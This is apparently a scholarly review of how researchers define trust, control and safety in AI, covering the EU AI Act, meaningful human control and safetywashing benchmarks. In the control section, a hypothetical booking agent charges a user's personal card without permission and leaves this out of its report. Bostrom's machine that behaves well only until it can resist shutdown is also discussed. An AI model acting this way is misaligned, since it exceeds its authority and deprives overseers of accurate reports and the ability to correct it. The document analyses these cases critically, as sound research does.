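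Jacovi and colleagues note that some researchers call warranted trust "calibrated", but the two can differ. Suppose users follow a model's advice 98 per cent of the time when the advice is nearly always right. Researchers then reduce the model's accuracy to 60 per cent, and users still follow its advice 90 per cent of the time. Their trust fell, so it is partly warranted, but it is still far too high. Lowering the accuracy shows whether trust depends on the model's quality, but researchers need another measure to tell whether users trust it the right amount.

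Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it implies that the developer has an obligation, but the idea of a contract leaves open who writes the terms. If the developer writes them alone, they may not protect users very much, because a company could promise only what its model already does well and leave out what its customers care about most.

### Trustworthiness at two ethics conferences

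In a review published in October 2025, Mehrotra and colleagues examined how AI ethics researchers use the word "trustworthiness". They found 241 papers from AIES and FAccT since 2018 that contained the word in their main text. They removed six extended abstracts, then kept the 43 papers that contributed to understanding a system's trustworthiness and did more than mention the need for it. The review does not cover AIES 2025 because the proceedings came out too late.

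Three researchers first coded a quarter of the papers independently. Their agreement was 0.62, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.91 after they discussed their differences and revised their codes. The lower figure is probably the better measure of how clear the concept was before that discussion.

They identified seven themes, which put trustworthiness in different places:

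| Theme | Example from the papers | Where to look for trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Telling users how uncertain an answer is | The system and what its makers disclose |
| Benchmarks, audits and compliance | Certification labels | The system, as outsiders assess it |
| Perceived human likeness | Users' one-sided relationships with chatbots | The user's perception |
| Ethics, fairness and respect for users' intent | Fair ways of obtaining data | The system's treatment of people |
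| Wider society and regulation | Public trust in institutions | The organisations and rules around the system |
| Justified reliance | Warranted trust | The link between the system and its user |
| Established models and standards | Lee and See's model, ISO definitions | The user or the system, depending on the model |

Mehrotra and colleagues see a tension between transparency and technical robustness. A reliable system that nobody can interpret may be trustworthy if trustworthiness depends on demonstrated reliability, but not if it depends on transparency. The theme of human likeness conflicts with purely technical definitions because people respond to chatbots socially, regardless of the chatbots' error rates. Researchers who study institutions cannot fully assess a system without considering the organisation accountable for its mistakes.

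The papers also emphasise different things from ML safety research. Mehrotra and colleagues compared the 43 papers with an international standard on trustworthiness and found transparency in 21, accountability and explainability in 12 each, and safety in only three. They ask whether it makes sense to study a system's trustworthiness without considering its safety. One of them, Roel Dobbe, had earlier argued that mathematics alone cannot remove the vagueness of "safe".

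Even in these papers, researchers often confused trust with trustworthiness. Some measured trustworthiness by how often participants agreed with the AI. By that measure, the AI would have been rated more trustworthy with the user who followed all 100 answers than with the one who caught 15 of its mistakes. In 34 of the 43 papers, the researchers did not explicitly validate their measures or results, for instance by testing them with users.

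Mehrotra and colleagues also doubt that companies will tell users how far to trust their products. If customers trust a product too much, calibrating their trust would require the company to publish information that reduces sales. The same doubt applies to Alglave's ten kinds of reason, since the company that builds an agent usually decides which of them users see.

### The objection that nobody can trust a machine

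Some philosophers think this discussion misuses the word "trust". *In AI We Trust* (2020), by the philosopher Mark Ryan, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. On most accounts of trust, the trusted party must be able either to care about the person who trusts them or to bear responsibility for letting that person down, and AI can do neither. Ryan worries that calling AI trustworthy makes it seem human and draws attention away from the people who build and use it.

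The argument draws on the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trust, which can be betrayed, and mere reliance. Immanuel Kant's neighbours supposedly set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had overslept, they would have been late, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never committed to keeping time for anyone. An AI is arguably in a similar position, except that it could not make a commitment even if asked.

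Jacovi and colleagues reply that "trust" is appropriate when people attribute intentions to an AI and "reliance" is better when they don't. This describes how people use the word, but it doesn't answer Ryan's objection, because people can be wrong about intentions. A driver who feels betrayed by a car that won't start, for example, mistakenly believes the car has intentions.

A stronger reply uses Katherine Hawley's account, which Jacovi and colleagues also draw on. For Hawley, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to keep it. The commitment doesn't have to involve affection or even morality. Ferrario applies this to AI by treating the documented requirements for a system as its commitments. But a provider made these commitments, not the software, so if the system breaks them, the provider has let somebody down. On this reading,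 a person who trusts an AI is trusting the people behind it, which is close to Ryan's position.

The objection hardly affects research on calibration. Lee and See's definition requires an expectation of help and some vulnerability, and a researcher could replace "trust" with "confident reliance" throughout the example of 100 choices without changing any of the numbers. The objection matters more in policy, where people may hear "trustworthy AI" as a claim about the machine's character. The AI Act partly avoids this problem because it places legal duties on providers and on organisations that use AI. But a patient who reads on a poster that the hospital's AI is trustworthy may not learn which company has those duties. *Keep Trusting* also observes that philosophers still have no consensus on what makes an AI system trustworthy.

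### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

One stated purpose of the AI Act, quoted in *Beyond Trustworthy AI*, is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". According to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023), the reasoning is that if the EU regulates the risks of AI, people will trust it more and buy more goods and services that use it, and innovation will follow.

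In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that this reasoning depends on a "simplistic" idea of trust. They say the EU chose to understand trustworthiness as the acceptability of a system's risks. They reviewed research on institutional trust and on AI in the public sector, and concluded that the EU was overselling what its regulation could achieve. In a 2022 version of the paper, they also warned that people's trust in AI systems might not match how trustworthy those systems are.

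Suppose a public agency uses AI to detect benefit fraud, and the system wrongly suspends payments to 50 of 10,000 claimants. Officials might accept this 0.5 per cent error rate given the money saved. A claimant who can't pay the rent may want to know whether the agency will correct the mistake quickly, whether a person will listen, and why the agency chose to save money this way. If the answers are bad, the claimant has good reason to distrust the system even though regulators have accepted its risks.

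The EU could reply that the Act requires more than a low level of risk, since it also has rules on human oversight, transparency and documentation. A product that meets the requirements receives a CE mark, the label also found on toys and electrical goods. Most people can't evaluate an AI system themselves, so a reliable mark would let them depend on somebody else's evaluation. Jacovi and colleagues regard expert judgement as a legitimate basis for trust, provided the evaluation itself is trustworthy.

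Ferrario notes, however, that providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, may be able to use an internal procedure instead of an independent assessment. Applicants who trusted the mark would partly be trusting the provider's opinion of its own product. That trust might be warranted if the provider was careful, but applicants couldn't tell from the mark alone whether it was.

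Once the postponed requirements apply, the EU could survey whether people trust AI more than before. An increase would fit the aim of promoting uptake, but would not by itself show that the Act had worked. If people came to trust good and bad systems equally, those harmed by the bad ones would be worse off. Researchers would have to compare people's trust in particular systems with how well those systems perform, including for people who never chose to use them, like the benefit claimant.

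## Three meanings of "control"

People who do not fully trust an AI agent may still use it if they can control it. Long and Chilton describe an agent whose user asks it to book a flight to a conference. It finds a suitable flight and tries to pay from the company's account, which has expired. It then pays with the user's personal card, which is saved on the booking page, and reports only that the flight is booked, so the user does not know that their own card was charged.

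Whether a user has lost control depends on what "control" means. ML safety researchers mostly ask whether people can keep a very capable AI acting as they intend. HCI researchers ask whether a user can steer a tool, and ethics researchers ask whether somebody can be held responsible for what a system did. A system can be under control in only some of these senses. For example, a soldier may steer a drone precisely even if nobody is ever held responsible for the people it kills, and a company may accept full liability for a car that its passengers cannot stop.

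### A machine that could resist

The control problem, as Bostrom described it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, arises because a machine may have different aims from the people who built it and be better than they are at getting its way. Such a machine would have a reason to behave well only while people could still switch it off, so years of good behaviour would be little evidence that it shared their aims. Bostrom divided possible remedies into those that limit what the machine can do and those that shape its goals. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) reports general agreement that confinement and off switches are at best temporary measures.

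Yampolskiy also collected more than 30 published definitions of the control problem and related terms. Some are about preventing any advanced AI from escaping human control, others are about getting an AI to do what people want, and one is "AI 'doing the right thing.'" He defines the problem as how humanity can remain "safely in control" while benefiting from a superior intelligence, a definition that leaves open what being in control involves.

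He makes this more precise with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without being told to, on the assumption that exercise would do them good. At each step, the passenger's words matter less, although the car may serve their interests better.

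Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot fully control advanced AI. His standard is demanding, since he holds that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when human existence is at stake. Nobody fully controls an aircraft by that standard either. People could have a great deal of control over advanced AI even if he is right, although he doubts that this would be enough.

The car that drives to the gym also illustrates why alignment and control do not always go together. Arvan's *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* treats ensuring human control over AI and fitting its goals to human values as two related problems. People could be unable to stop an AI that shares their goals, or could securely confine one whose goals are terrible. Researchers have not always distinguished the two problems, and MIRI's staff originally suggested "alignment" as a synonym for the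 control problem. Some researchers now use "AI control" more narrowly, for safeguards meant to prevent serious harm from an AI even if it is misaligned.

### High automation with high human control

HCI researchers inherited a scale on which people lose control as machines gain it. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the ten-level scale in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 5 it carries out a suggestion if the person approves, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The car industry's six levels for self-driving cars follow the same pattern.

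Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this trade-off between automation and human control is unnecessary. Shneiderman, a computer scientist, admits that he repeated the one-dimensional view in his own textbook. He now puts automation and human control on separate axes and urges designers to aim for high levels of both when a task is complex and poorly understood. A modern camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still chooses the subject and the moment. A surgical robot can let a surgeon make finer cuts in hard-to-reach places.

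He does not recommend this combination for everything. An airbag has to inflate before a driver could approve it, so it needs high automation and no human control at the moment of use. A pianist wants low automation and high human control, because the pleasure comes from mastering the instrument. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, a recent chapter, also presents the framework as a way to judge which contexts call for quick automatic action and which for human learning.

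A design can also have too much automation or too much human control. Shneiderman gives Boeing's 737 MAX as an example of excessive automation. Its software pushed the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. The designers believed that the software could not fail, left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Shneiderman's examples of excessive human control include cars that a drunk driver can start. A breath test linked to the ignition would prevent this.

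High automation and high control can coexist because they usually apply to different decisions. A lift passenger chooses the floor, and the lift controls the motor. For any single decision, more automation still means less control, since either the passenger or the lift chooses the floor. Designers who want both therefore have to work out which decisions matter to the user. Shneiderman's framework encourages designers to do this, but a travel company would still have to find out for itself whether its customers care which card a flight is charged to.

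The framework also assumes that a machine will respond to its controls. The 737 MAX pilots had a way to switch off the software, and it would have worked if they had known how to use it in time. Bostrom was worried about machines that would resist being switched off.

### What music tools have to do with superintelligence

Terry and colleagues connect the HCI question to the ML safety one in two sentences. They note that people often want to control a model's work more directly, in tasks from medical assistance to making music. They write that the alignment literature "has described this general problem as the 'control problem'", and cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

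In both problems, someone has trouble getting a system to behave differently. A composer who finds a model's melody too cheerful can hear the fault and discard the result, and a slider that changes the model's probabilities may be enough to fix it. The model has no goal of producing cheerful melodies that would lead it to disable the slider. In Bostrom's problem, however, the machine may understand that people want to correct it and act to prevent them, and they may get only one attempt.

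Equating the two also changes who has control. Bostrom's problem concerns the people who build a superintelligence and, because of what it might do, everyone else. A slider gives control to whoever is using the tool. These two kinds of control can conflict, for example when a user wants more direct control over a model to get help making a biological weapon.

Earlier in the paper, Terry and colleagues cite the same book for malicious or deceptive AI, one of the topics they deliberately give limited coverage. They therefore keep Bostrom's term "control problem" but set aside much of the problem it names. The mistake has little effect on their scheme, which does not depend on the comparison. They also discuss the need to intervene when a system starts to act unsafely, a concern that both fields share. Still, a designer who learned the term from their paper could reasonably conclude that better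 interfaces would solve the control problem.

### From the kill chain to moral reasons

Ethics researchers took their concept of control from arguments about weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it was a central theme in United Nations talks about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Critics feared that such weapons would fail to distinguish civilians from soldiers. Some also thought it wrong in principle for a machine to decide who dies. Another worry was the "responsibility gap", in which a machine wrongly kills someone and nobody can fairly be blamed.

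Armed forces could answer that a person remained "in the loop" or "in the kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains why many people found this requirement too loose. The operator may have little time and see only part of the situation, and people tend to accept what an automated system proposes. The word "meaningful" excludes an operator who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on.

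Diplomats found it easier to agree on the phrase "meaningful human control" than on its meaning. Liu and Xu report that both supporters and critics of autonomous weapons endorse the idea, but that it still has no universally accepted definition and is not part of international humanitarian law. This makes it a good example of a boundary object.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to specify what meaningful human control requires. They began with the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. On this theory, people have the right kind of control if the process by which they decide responds to reasons and is their own. A man with agoraphobia may see that he ought to help someone in the street, yet be unable to leave his house. His decisions do not respond well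 enough to a reason he accepts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory by treating an autonomous system as part of the process through which people decide and act. They derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, in hypothetical cases as well as the actual one. For example, a commander may want to spare any building with children inside. A drone that destroys an empty building has not tracked this reason if it would also have attacked with children there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a program that distinguished wolves from huskies by looking for snow. It gave good results on its test photographs, but would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

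*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with classic control theory, which focuses on the causal connection between a controller and a machine. A drone may obey every movement of a joystick while the person holding it has no idea what the target is. An engineer could call that excellent control, but it would fail the tracking condition because the drone's behaviour would not depend on the reasons that matter.

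Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and appreciates their own responsibility for its effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to be responsible at the moment of a crash, but we can trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving. With complex machines, someone other than the operator may be responsible. A pilot, for example, has a duty to check before take-off whether the aircraft's automatic systems will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. If the designers made that impossible to find out, responsibility may trace back to them.

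Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system should track, which could be those of an operator, a programmer or a legislature. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad ends. A dictator's weapons might meet the definition if they track his reasons perfectly, unless one argues that his reasons are not the relevant ones. That argument would have to come from ethics or law rather than from the definition.

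### Four properties that engineers could build

Tracking and tracing give engineers little practical guidance. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), by a team of engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, turns them into four properties of a system of people and AI. One of its two examples is a hiring tool that scores recorded interviews by the applicant's facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark, and nobody receives an explanation of the scores.

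| Property | What it requires | What it could mean for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| A moral operational design domain | Limits on where the system ought to operate, as well as where it can | The employer decides whether to judge people by their faces at all |
| Compatible representations | People and AI understand the task, and each other's limits, in ways that fit together | Applicants, managers and the tool work with the same idea of "teamwork" |
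| Ability and authority to match responsibility | People answer only for what they have the authority and ability to change | Managers assess applicants themselves and do not merely approve the scores |
| Links between the AI's actions and people | Those who make decisions know they are responsible, and others can trace an outcome back to them | A rejected applicant can find out who set the pass mark |

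The property about ability and authority is probably the most useful in practice, because an auditor can check it. Under it, a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. Suppose a manager has the final say on 500 applicants and only two hours to review them. That leaves about 14 seconds for each, so the manager has full authority but hardly any ability to use it. If the tool discriminates, blaming the manager would be unfair. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn against making people scapegoats in this way.

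They arrived at the four properties by brainstorming and illustrated them with two imagined cases, so it remains unclear whether systems built this way would have fewer responsibility gaps. They admit that moral limits are hard to enforce, partly because people disagree about them. They add that people may decide that using an AI is unacceptable in some settings.

### Oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with the same concerns under the name "human oversight". Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something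 similar. Providers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

This goes well beyond having someone in the loop. It resembles the property about ability and authority. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

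Article 14 is less demanding than meaningful human control in two respects. It requires that a person be able to step in when the system goes wrong, but not that the system itself respond to anyone's moral reasons. It also does not settle who is responsible if the overseer misses something. The Act's record-keeping rules may help investigators find out what happened, but a log of a manager's approval does not establish that the manager had time to think.

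Article 14 mostly leaves out the ML safety question. It contains no separate test for a system that might try to avoid being stopped, which is understandable in a law written mainly for products such as hiring software and medical devices. A stop button gives people control over a hiring tool because the tool will not interfere with the button. Article 14 has the same postponed dates as Article 15.

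### Setting goals and reaching them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers, companies and governments warn about losing control without first explaining what control is. The paper quotes a definition of AI loss of control as a situation in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. This definition describes a failure to restrain the AI, but not the control people had before the failure. The paper bases its criticism on a reading of the literature, not a count, but Yampolskiy's collection supports it, since most of the definitions there describe a problem without explaining what "control" means.

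Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to happen anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens regardless, or the result of a fair lottery, because nobody can reliably win one. Whoever sets the goals, whether a person, a company or humanity, needs a system for achieving them. Under this definition, control has four aspects.

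- The person or group can set goals and change them when circumstances change.
- The system has a working control loop. It senses what is happening, decides what to do, acts, and senses again.
- It has "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of its parts are sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole.

A heating system can illustrate all four. The owner sets the temperature to 20°C and can change it to 18°C tomorrow. The thermostat measures the temperature and turns the boiler on or off. The boiler has to be powerful enough to maintain the chosen temperature in a blizzard, and an energy-saving program must not cap the temperature at 16°C without the owner's knowledge. If any of these fails, the owner loses some control over the temperature.

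This definition focuses on what people can still do themselves rather than what they can make an AI do. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, courts that receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can check may no longer be able to reach reliable verdicts. Chin and colleagues also stress that control depends on who has it and at what level. A delivery company does not control how its drivers steer, but it can still control whether parcels arrive on time.

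The definition is so broad that it covers a broken thermostat, an airline chatbot that promises a discount against company policy, and human extinction. Christiano objected to the broad sense of "alignment" because almost anyone could claim to be working on it, and the same objection applies here. A government that wants to reduce the risk of an AI takeover would still need a narrower term for that risk.

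The phrase "plausibly attainable" creates a subtler difficulty. Suppose people come to depend on an AI that they cannot switch off. Switching it off is then no longer plausibly attainable, so they could give up that goal, reliably achieve their remaining goals, and seem to be in control. Chin and colleagues can reply that losing the ability to set goals in some area counts as a partial loss of control. But recognising that loss requires comparing people's present options with their past ones, which is not part of the short definition.

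### Should people want more control?

The works discussed so far treat human control as something to preserve, apart from cases of excess such as a drunk driver. In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2022) doubts that this is always right. He observes that Bostrom and Russell write as if having as much control as possible were good. In the rest of life, our judgment depends on the kind of control, since self-control is usually a virtue but complete control over another person is slavery.

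Nyholm applies this distinction to machines. If a robot looks and behaves like a person, wanting complete control over it may represent something bad, even if the robot feels nothing. If an AI is more like an extension of its user, controlling it may be a kind of self-control. For example, a recovering gambler might set up an AI to block betting sites. Nyholm's "new control problem" is to work out when complete control over robots and AI is unambiguously good and when there is something wrong with wanting it.

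According to Chin and colleagues' summary of the exchange, Vacek replied that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable. This position seems sensible for humanoid robots. Considerable control over a person is not always wrong, as when a parent stops a small child from running into the road, so a robot's likeness to a person cannot by itself make control over it wrong.

Nyholm asks whether control is good or bad in itself, apart from its consequences. His doubt therefore doesn't affect most of Bostrom's argument, because people have an excellent reason to control a machine that might kill everyone, even if controlling it is somewhat distasteful. The doubt is more relevant to how people use tools they already control. For example, an employer who has complete control over software that monitors staff can use it to exert a good deal of control over them.

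### Who authorised the card?

The travel agent does not pose Bostrom's problem, because its user can remove the card from the website or stop using the agent without the agent trying to prevent it. An ML safety researcher might still recognise a pattern in its behaviour. The agent met an obstacle, got round it with access that nobody had given it for that purpose, and left this out of its report. The same pattern could be dangerous in a far more capable agent with access to more than a card.

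Shneiderman would probably see high automation and too little human control over one decision. The agent could fix this by telling the user that the company account has expired and asking whether to use the personal card. Answering would take the user a few seconds, and a flight booking, unlike an airbag, can usually wait that long.

The agent failed to meet the tracking condition, even if the user had plenty of money and did not mind the charge. If the user had needed the money on that card for rent, the agent would have charged it anyway, because it neither knew this nor asked. It therefore did not track the user's reasons. Tracing depends on what the designers understood. If they knew that the agent could choose among saved cards and decided to allow it, the charge traces back to them. If nobody had thought about it, the user may have to pay the charge and also be blamed for having saved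 the card.

Article 14 would not apply, because the AI Act does not list travel booking as a high-risk use. But the agent would still do badly by Article 14's standard, because the user could reverse the payment only after noticing it, and the agent's message gave them no reason to look.

Under Chin and colleagues' definition, whether control was lost depends on the level considered. The user was in control of the goal of getting to the conference, since they will get there, but not of the goal of having the company pay. The control loop failed at the sensing stage because the message hid the change of card, so the user did not know there was anything to correct. The company may not have lost any control, unless it requires staff to pay for travel through the company account.

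Long and Chilton describe the mistake as one of authorisation. The agent treated permission to book the flight as permission to choose how to pay for it. A better model of the user's preferences would not have been enough, because an agent that is 95 per cent confident the user would agree to the charge still does not have the user's agreement. They conclude that an agent deciding whether to act or ask should consider the limits of its authority as well as its uncertainty about the task.

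A permission, like the $100 rule about airports, can outlast its purpose. Long and Chilton imagine a user who allows the personal card to be used once, keeps allowing it because it is convenient, and ends up routinely lending money to their employer.

Designers cannot solve the problem by having the agent ask about everything. A user who has to confirm the airport, the seat, the baggage, the insurance and the card may soon approve each request without reading it, like the operator who presses a button when a light comes on. The user would then have no more control than before, even though the company that made the agent would have a record of their consent to every charge.

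## What differing definitions cost, and whether shared ones help

A designer who misunderstands "control problem" might spend a year working on interfaces, believing they will control a superintelligence. A regulator who misunderstands "robustness" might accept the wrong test. Such harms are hard to measure because people who misunderstand each other often don't notice. Researchers have instead measured possible effects of misunderstanding, such as researchers in two fields rarely writing papers together, and practices that vague terms might allow, such as presenting a more capable AI model as a safer one.

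### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labeled a paper "safety" if it had only safety keywords, "ethics" if it had only ethics keywords, and "mixed" if it had both. They labeled authors the same way, based on all their papers together.

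Roytburg and Miller linked any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper. They found that 83.1 per cent of the links joined people in the same camp. Their data contained 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors, so if people chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 51 per cent. The difference is strong evidence that the camps are separate.

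However, another 2,328 authors, or 51 per cent of those with at least two papers, were mixed, and the headline figure seems to leave out their links. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' links are to other safety researchers, and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' links are to other ethics researchers. Suppose there are 1,000 links within the safety camp. For these to be 73.5 per cent of the total, about 361 more must lead out of it. If all 361 lead to ethics researchers, the ethics camp must have about 773 internal links, and the share of links within camps is

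(1,000 + 773) / (1,000 + 773 + 361) = 83.1 per cent.

This matches the published figure exactly, which leaves no links to a third group. Either the calculation excluded the mixed authors or it assigned each of them to a camp. If it excluded them, "four out of five collaborations" applies to only about half of the regular authors in these fields.

The other well-known result concerns people who connect the two fields. Chains of co-authors link safety researchers to ethics researchers, and the 1 per cent of authors with the most connections lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains. Roytburg and Miller conclude that exchange between the fields depends on a few individuals. But when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the top 1 per cent still lay on 52.9 per cent of the chains. Prolific authors connect almost any two groups in a network like this, and the division between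 safety and ethics adds only about five percentage points to their share.

The evidence from distances in the network is also mixed. Of the pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers is only 15.0 per cent, so by this measure ethics researchers are further from one another than from safety researchers.

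The study also can't detect one word used in two senses, because each term is assigned to a camp's keyword list in advance. "AI control" and "AI robustness" are on the safety list, and "meaningful human control" and "trustworthy AI" are on the ethics list. An ethics paper that used "AI robustness" to mean a hospital ward's ability to cope without its software would count as partly a safety paper, and the data would not show the difference in meaning. The safety list also includes "testing" and "validation", which an author in any field might use.

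The separation also doesn't show that vocabulary keeps people apart. Safety and ethics researchers have different conferences, funders and university departments, and Roytburg and Miller themselves think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Their recommendations are joint conference tracks with mixed review panels, benchmarks that test a model for jailbreaks and unfairness together, and research that combines the two fields' methods. They do not include a glossary. The interviews by Bo and colleagues also suggest that shared definitions would leave some disagreements unresolved. For example, agreeing on the meaning of "trust" would not persuade a researcher who thinks qualitative evidence is easy to manipulate.

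Differing definitions may also lead researchers to duplicate work. Gilbert's complaint that ML researchers were reinventing HCI under new names implies that they wasted effort, but it includes no estimate of how much. Estimating that would require matching new methods with older ones and judging whether the older ones would have worked. An editor with access to peer reviews could also check whether reviewers from another field reject papers because they read a key term differently.

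### When a more capable model counts as a safer one

The evidence is better on what happens when researchers leave "safety" itself undefined. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety mostly measure general ability. If they do, a company can train a larger model, get higher safety scores, and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

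They took the results of 26 chat models on ordinary capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and medical knowledge. Using a statistical method called principal component analysis, they combined each model's results into one capabilities score, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other.

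About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability. MT-Bench, which tests how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7 per cent, while the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at only 67.5 per cent on average. "Alignment", as MT-Bench measures it, is therefore at least as closely tied to general capability as the capability benchmarks typically are to one another.

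In several areas, researchers had used one word for properties that change in quite different ways as models improve. In the table, a higher score always means a safer result.

| Word | A benchmark closely tied to capability | A benchmark that is not |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness (images) | Naturally confusing photographs: 98% | Calculated changes to pixels: −42% |
| Ethics | Recognising everyday moral norms: 82% | Not repeating the answer a user prefers: −67% |
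| Bias | Questions whose text contains the answer: 77% | Questions that the text leaves open: −37% |
| Calibration | Brier score: 96% | Root mean squared calibration error: 20% |

For robustness and calibration, Ren and colleagues compared the results with the models' accuracy instead of the combined score. The row on robustness would matter to anyone drafting a technical standard. A developer who improves an image classifier's general performance will probably make it handle unusual photographs better, but should not expect it to resist an attacker.

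The row on calibration shows how the confusion can arise in the mathematics. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time is therefore perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time. But the Brier score, on which lower is better, adds a second term to the calibration error. For a model that answers yes-or-no questions with a fixed confidence and is right in a share p of cases, that term is p(1 − p). The first model scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so if the Brier score is used to measure calibration, the second model looks better calibrated when it is only more accurate.

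The jangle fallacy, a term from psychology, is the assumption that two things differ because they have different names. Ren and colleagues suspect that some safety research commits it, but they warn against relying on definitions to prevent it. One bias benchmark includes questions whose text contains the answer, clearly presented as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, yet Google DeepMind reported results on the comparison questions as a safety metric.

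A benchmark can correlate highly with general capability and still measure safety. A hospital choosing between two models will want the one that makes fewer dangerous mistakes, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues are asking where safety researchers should spend their time. They argue that if a problem will shrink as models improve, researchers should work on something else. That is a sensible way to allocate effort, but it makes "safety research" a narrower term than "research that makes AI safer", so readers need to know which is meant.

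*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that safety also depends on users and settings. GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 cannot. Consistent with this, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −87.5 per cent between capability and scores on a benchmark where knowledge useful for biological weapons lowers the score. The same improvement can therefore raise a model's score on one safety benchmark and lower it on another.

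The models in *Safetywashing* are now old, and the pattern may not hold for newer ones. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI agents, reports that the correlation between capability and a measure of misalignment was about −0.45 among 21 models but only −0.16 when the sample was expanded to 40. Among models from the same organisation, the correlations between capability and safety varied in sign and averaged near zero. Models with similar scores for knowledge and reasoning also differed in safety, so a developer's choices seem to matter. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents in several benchmarks recognised an action as unsafe and did it anyway, which a test of moral knowledge would miss.

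It is unclear how much of the harm comes from vague language. Ren and colleagues blame three habits: people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe their work in terms that appeal to funders. An undefined word makes all three easier, but a company that wants good publicity could also choose a flattering definition. The correlations show how a developer could mislead people, but not how often this has happened or how much money went to the wrong research.

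### What people meant by a fair risk score

In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) use a well-documented public quarrel caused by the word "fairness" to work out how a group might find the source of such a disagreement. They come from fields including law, computer science, applied mathematics and HCI, and had seen colleagues misunderstand one another at workshops.

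| Field | Some meanings of "fair" | A possible objection to a court's risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Decisions do not treat people differently because of a trait such as race, or put one group at an unjustified disadvantage; people can see and challenge the evidence | The defendant cannot find out how the program works |
| Philosophy | People would accept the rules without knowing their own place in society; bad luck does not decide what happens to them | The score counts a deprived childhood against the defendant |
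| Computer science | Similar people get similar scores; error rates are the same for each group | The program wrongly labels one group high-risk more often |

People within each field also disagree. Some US judges think equal protection permits admissions policies that consider race to remedy past discrimination, and others think it forbids them. Computer scientists have many statistical definitions of fairness, and a system can satisfy one of them in an absurd way. Mulligan and colleagues imagine a model that accepts 80 per cent of men after studying their applications. To equalise the acceptance rates, it accepts 80 per cent of women at random, without considering their qualifications.

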